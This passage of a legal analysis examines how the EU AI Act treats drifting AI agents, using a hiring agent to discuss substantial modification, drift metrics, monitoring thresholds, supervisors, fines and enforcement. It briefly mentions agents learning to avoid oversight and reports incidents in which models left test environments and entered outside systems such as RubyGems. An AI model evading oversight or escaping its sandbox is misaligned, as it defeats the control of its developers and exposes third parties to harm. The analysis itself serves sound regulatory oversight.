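Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance from a new conformity assessment, but it mentions only systems that continue to learn after release. Planned changes to other systems should not need one either, because they fall outside the definition of "substantial modification" in Article 3(23). The table applies these rules to four common changes.

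| Change to the hiring agent | Probably not a substantial modification | Probably a substantial modification |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | A second certificate register that the provider has already described and tested | A tool that scores recorded video interviews |
| Changed prompt | A new layout for the written reasons, with unchanged scores in tests | An unplanned instruction to give extra points for experience at large firms |
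| Accumulated memory | Notes on file formats, within limits the provider has tested | Notes on candidates a recruiter liked, which start to change the ranking |
| Model update by the supplier | A planned move to the next version, after it has passed the tests listed in the documentation | An unannounced version that gives some groups lower scores |

The last two changes are the hardest to classify. One note in the agent's memory may have no effect, but a hundred together may change who gets an interview, so the modification has no clear date. A model update happens on a specific date, but the software company may not know when.

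Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification without specifying who must make it. Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies another provider's high-risk system becomes the provider of that system. Read literally, these rules could make the maker of a language model the provider of every hiring agent that an update affects, even agents it doesn't know about. It makes more sense to hold the software company responsible, because it chose the model and can often keep the agent on a fixed version. Where it cannot, its agreement with the model's maker should require notice before each update, with enough time to test.

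The Commission's planned guidelines on substantial modification could settle these questions. A document on IPEX, a platform where the EU's parliaments exchange information, shows that the Commission was also preparing guidelines on monitoring after release.

### Adaptation, learning and drift

Nannini and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an agent's behaviour can change after release.

- Anticipated adaptation: the agent chooses among documented tools or uses what it has found during the same run. For example, it searches a register for application 37 but not for application 38. This is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it.
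- Continued learning: use of the agent changes the model itself. The software company might retrain it every month on the lists that recruiters approved. Each retraining could be a substantial modification unless the original assessment covered it.
- Emergent drift: the agent finds new ways to combine its tools, builds up memory that shifts its behaviour, goes beyond its documented uses or learns to avoid oversight. Nobody decided on the change, and nobody may notice it.

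The boundary between adaptation and drift is less clear when an agent writes its own notes, because the software company plans the memory feature but cannot plan what the agent will write there. The company can still test how much the notes could affect the ranking, for example by filling the memory with one-sided notes and checking whether the ranking changes. If the ranking stays within the documented limits, the company can more easily defend later notes of the same kind as anticipated adaptation.

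Behavioural drift also fits poorly with older EU product law, from which the Act took the idea of substantial modification. Under the Commission's non-binding Blue Guide to product rules, as Nannini and colleagues describe it, a software change counts as a substantial modification if it alters the product's functions or performance in a way the risk assessment did not anticipate and changes or increases the risk, and if the modified product is then made available or put into service. They argue that this test suits separate updates, not an agent that changes a little with every run, and call the mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework.

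Article 43(4) of the AI Act removes part of that tension by requiring a new assessment even if the provider never sells the changed system to anyone else. It therefore does not matter whether a drifting agent has been "made available" again. It remains unclear how much gradual change requires a new assessment.

Nannini and colleagues recommend saving versions of the agent's tools, memory and rules at fixed intervals to distinguish drift from chance. If recruiters complain in June that the shortlists have become worse since March, the software company needs the version saved in March to establish whether the agent or the applicants have changed. It can run that version and the current one on the same applications and compare the results.

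### How researchers have tried to measure drift

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes an Agent Stability Index for groups of agents that work together. The index combines 12 measures in four categories:

`ASI = 0.30·C + 0.25·T + 0.25·I + 0.20·B`

- `C`, consistency of responses: whether the agent gives similar answers to equivalent inputs, reasons in a similar way, and is as accurate as its confidence suggests.
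- `T`, tool use: which tools it calls, in what order and with what inputs.
- `I`, coordination: how often the agents agree, how many messages they need to hand over a task, and whether they keep to their roles.
- `B`, limits of behaviour: the length of outputs, new types of error, and how often people have to intervene.

Each letter stands for the average of three measures, scaled so that 1 means perfect stability. The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. The index then covers 50 interactions at a time, and an agent counts as drifting if its index stays below 0.75 for three such periods in a row.

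Rath applied the index to 847 workflows in business automation, finance and compliance. Half of the workflows that drifted fell below 0.85, an early sign of drift, within 73 interactions. Stable systems completed 87.3% of their tasks and needed 0.31 human interventions per task, while drifting systems completed 50.6% and needed 0.98. With three countermeasures combined (condensing the agents' memory, avoiding or resetting unstable agents, and showing agents examples of their earlier behaviour), the index was 0.89 after 200 interactions, compared with 0.67 without them.

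Rath simulated all 847 workflows and generated the labels for correct answers artificially, so these figures depend on the simulation's assumptions and do not show how fast real agents drift. Nannini and colleagues nevertheless call the study empirical and cite it as showing that degradation is measurable.

The comparison between stable and drifting systems is also partly circular. Human intervention is one of the 12 measures in the index, so systems with a low index will tend to need more intervention by definition.

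The index is still useful as a list of things to monitor, but it would suit the hiring agent poorly as a single alarm. A quarter of it concerns coordination, which does not apply to an agent working alone. An agent could also start giving completely different scores without setting off the alarm. If two of the three consistency measures fell to zero and everything else stayed perfect, the index would be 0.80, which is still above the threshold.

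Any threshold must also allow for ordinary variation between runs. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) examined this variation in tests with a single question and answer. At a temperature of 0.7, which allows a lot of randomness, every output was different in some tests. At a temperature of zero, the share of distinct outputs could be as low as 9%. A company that compares the wording of the hiring agent's reasons may therefore see meaningless changes every week. Scores and shortlists are better to monitor because they affect applicants directly.

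### A monitoring threshold for the hiring agent

Suppose the software company writes 50 pairs of test applications from welders. Each pair is identical except that one application names a certificate in the register and the other names an equivalent foreign certificate that the register omits. According to the agent's documentation, a missing entry must not lower a score, so the average difference in scores between the two groups should be close to zero.

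The score of an unchanged application varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 3 points, as in the earlier example. If the company scores every application once a week, the standard error of the average gap is:

`√(3² + 3²) / √50 = 0.6`

The company sets the alarm at a gap of 1.5 points to the disadvantage of foreign certificates, which is 2.5 standard errors.

| Real gap | Chance that a weekly test sets off the alarm |
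|---|---|
| None | 0.6% |
| 1 point | 20% |
| 2 points | 80% |

If false alarms occur in 0.6% of weeks, the company has about a 28% chance of at least one over a year. It can repeat the test after each alarm and act only if the second result also exceeds 1.5 points. This nearly eliminates false alarms, and the company still has about a 95% chance of detecting a two-point gap within three weeks.

The weekly test would miss a one-point gap in most weeks, even though one point kept application 37 off the shortlist. The company could detect such a gap reliably by scoring each application ten times a week. The standard error would then fall to 0.19, and an alarm set at 0.5 points would catch a one-point gap in nearly every test. This requires 1,000 scores a week instead of 100, a modest amount of work for a product that decides who gets an interview.

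After an alarm, the company should pause the affected function, compare the current model, prompt, tools and memory with the saved versions, and rerun the test with each of them. The alarm alone does not prove that a substantial modification or a serious incident has occurred. If an unplanned change caused the gap and the agent no longer meets the technical requirements, it needs a new conformity assessment. If real applicants lost their chance of an interview because of the gap, the company must also consider whether to report a serious incident.

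If the company runs the test on a clean copy of the agent, the test will miss drift caused by notes in the agent's memory for a particular employer, so the company should also test with copies of those notes. The test also reuses the same 100 applications, so it cannot reveal new problems in real ones, such as a CV format that the agent misreads. Recruiters' corrections and random checks of rejected applications are therefore still necessary.

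### Is it unlawful to sell an agent whose drift nobody can trace?

Nannini and colleagues argue that companies cannot currently place high-risk agents on the EU market if the agents' behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced. A provider that cannot detect when its agent moves outside the limits the provider assessed cannot show that the agent still meets the requirements for logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, or that the provider's monitoring works.

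The argument is convincing for an agent that cannot be traced. Article 12 requires logs that help identify substantial modifications, and Article 72 requires the provider to evaluate whether the agent still complies. A provider cannot meet either requirement if it keeps no record of its agent's versions and memory and never repeats its tests.

This does not mean that high-risk agents are unlawful in general. Design choices largely determine how much an agent can drift. The software company can keep the model version fixed, limit the tools to a list and delete the memory after each vacancy, so that little can change unnoticed. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and Article 72 requires monitoring in proportion to the risks, but the Act does not require proof that an agent will never drift.

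In two footnotes, Nannini and colleagues write that only a system that assigns every proposed action to a level of oversight and records each human decision can meet the requirements, and that no published tools yet exist to demonstrate conformity for drift in multi-agent systems. Together, these claims would rule out almost every high-risk product made of several agents. But the Act does not prescribe such a system. The lack of an established method makes compliance harder to prove, but a provider may still describe its own method and explain why it is adequate.

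The paper is wrong about timing. In April 2026 it called this "the current legal position, not a future regulatory risk", but even before the postponement, the technical requirements for recruitment agents were not due to apply until August 2026. Elsewhere, the paper states more accurately that the requirements bind systems placed on the market after the applicable dates.

The amendment did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* records that both became applicable on 2 August 2026 for AI in regulated products. But like the right to an explanation, they apply only to high-risk systems, so they probably have no practical effect on the hiring agent before December 2027.

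The exemption for older systems may matter more than either date. A system loses it when its design changes significantly, but an agent that gradually fills its memory arguably keeps its original design. A private employer could therefore use an agent from 2027 whose behaviour drifts for years without the high-risk rules ever applying to it.

### Which authority is responsible

Since 2 August 2026, three bodies have shared enforcement of the Act's rules for AI systems, as EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) explains. The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, as well as systems in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most others, and the European Data Protection Supervisor is responsible for systems that EU institutions use.

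| Case | Who supervises the provider | Who supervises the user |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring agent built on another firm's model | National authority | National authority |
| Hiring agent sold by the maker of its model | AI Office | National authority |
| Loan agent that a bank builds and uses itself | Normally the national financial supervisor | The same |

Two nearly identical hiring agents built on the same model can have different supervisors, because the AI Office supervises agents that a provider builds on its own model. Under the European Union's amendment to the Act, this rule also covers companies in the same group, so a model maker cannot avoid the AI Office by selling the agent through a subsidiary. The rule has exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, border control, financial institutions and the administration of justice.

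A national authority that suspects a breach by a provider the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to act. The Office has four months to announce whether it will. Providers under its supervision also report serious incidents to the Office.

### What authorities can demand

Article 74 of the EU AI Act gives market surveillance authorities full access to the provider's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data, as far as their tasks require it. Article 21 also gives authorities access to logs under the provider's control. Employers must cooperate with the authorities under Article 26(12).

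An authority can see the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and if tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents have proved insufficient or have been exhausted. It is unclear whether the hiring agent's prompt counts as documentation or source code. If the prompt is in the technical documentation, the authority can read it without meeting these conditions. A provider that stores the prompt only in its software might argue that the conditions apply, but the authority could reply that the documentation is incomplete.

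The authority would often learn little about the agent's scores from the source code, because the language model produces them. The software company may have access to that model only through an online service and have no model files to hand over. The authority would probably learn more by running the agent on test applications.

The AI Office has the same basic powers, under more detailed rules. Under the European Union's amendment, it can inspect business premises, copy records, question staff, and order a company to explain its system or keep data. It can also accept a company's commitments and make them binding. If a company ignores a binding request or order, the Office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

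Bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents, but must now request them through the market surveillance authority. If several women complain to an equality body that the hiring agent rejected them after parental leave, the body could obtain the agent's test results this way. Any powers it has under other laws remain unchanged.

### Fines

Article 99 sets three maximum fines. In each case the limit for large companies is the higher of the two amounts.

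| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Most duties of providers and deployers, including the notices in Article 50 | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |

Fines for small and medium-sized companies are capped at the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover. A software company with a turnover of €40 million would therefore pay at most €1.2 million for breaching its duties as a provider, rather than €15 million. The EU's amendment extends this cap to small mid-caps, except for fines over prohibited practices. It also adds fines for providers and suppliers that fail to share the information Article 25 requires.

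Article 99(4), which sets the 3% limit, does not list Articles 72 and 73. A national authority can probably still penalise a provider that does not monitor its agent, because the quality management system required by Article 17 must include monitoring and incident reports. Member states can also set separate penalties. The AI Office, by contrast, can fine the companies it supervises for breaching any applicable provision of the Act.

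### Enforcement since August 2026

The hiring agent's emails must already comply with Article 50, and national authorities can enforce this now. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to EUbusiness. One channel is for companies that build on general-purpose models, so the software company can use it if the model's maker withholds information it must provide.

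The known enforcement steps so far concern the makers of large models. Soares (2026) reported on 21 September in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information, on security, independent testing and monitoring after release. The Commission had also asked for more transparency from providers that had not published summaries of their training data. These are early steps in an investigation and do not establish that a company broke the law.

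In one case, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not submitted a required report about an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public service for sharing software. This shows how much incident reporting depends on the company that had the incident. An employer or applicant would find it even harder to discover that a hiring agent's provider had not disclosed a problem.

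Staffing limits what authorities can check. Shortly before the new powers began, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the Commission's evaluation unit at 36 people. That unit examines the most advanced models, while national authorities will do most of the checking of recruitment agents. EUbusiness notes that effective enforcement depends on member states designating these authorities properly and giving them enough resources.

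### Do agents need new rules?

The Commission holds that existing law covers agents. When journalists asked in September 2026 about a proposal to slow the development of advanced AI, a spokesperson replied that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The Commission also told Soares that the makers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of training until they retire the model.

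Some critics doubt that the Act covers models before their release. Several companies had reported that models escaped from tests and entered other organisations' systems. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around "placing on the market" and "putting into service". It is therefore unclear how the AI Office can use its powers over an unreleased model. This objection is serious for model makers but hardly affects the hiring agent, which an employer buys and uses.

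Others accept that the powers exist but question their use. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes that the AI Office can already order companies to reduce risks and can recall dangerous models, but needs political support, staff and expertise. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute thinks requests for information are necessary but not enough. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin points out that a provider can respond to a restriction by announcing that it has fixed the problem or switched to another model. He wants regulators to clarify which precautions they can require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the provider has solved the problem.

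Pandit's point also applies to business agents. If an authority orders the software company to correct its hiring agent, the company could replace the model and say the fault is fixed. The authority would need its own test, such as the 50 pairs of applications, to check whether the new version treats foreign certificates fairly.

The Future Society, a policy organisation, objects to the technical details. Nannini and colleagues quote its conclusion that the standards being prepared "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents", but expect the standards to deal with some of these risks.

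The Commission has the better argument on whether the Act covers high-risk agents, because the duties to test, log, oversee and monitor all apply to the hiring agent whether or not the Act calls it an agent. But the critics are right that these duties are too vague in places. Without a new law, guidelines or standards could specify when accumulated memory becomes a substantial modification and what a provider must do when its supplier changes the model.

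Lawmakers would have to amend the Act to extend monitoring to agents outside the high-risk class, because guidelines could not do so. If the supplier agent begins to favour one bidder because of old notes in its memory, the Act does not require the manufacturer to notice. Other laws fill this gap only in part. According to Nannini and colleagues, the EU's general product safety rules probably do not cover stand-alone software, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers its cybersecurity but not the harm it may cause in normal operation. Whether lawmakers should close the gap is a harder question, since much of the harm from a bad purchasing decision falls on the manufacturer itself, unlike a bad shortlist, which harms rejected applicants.
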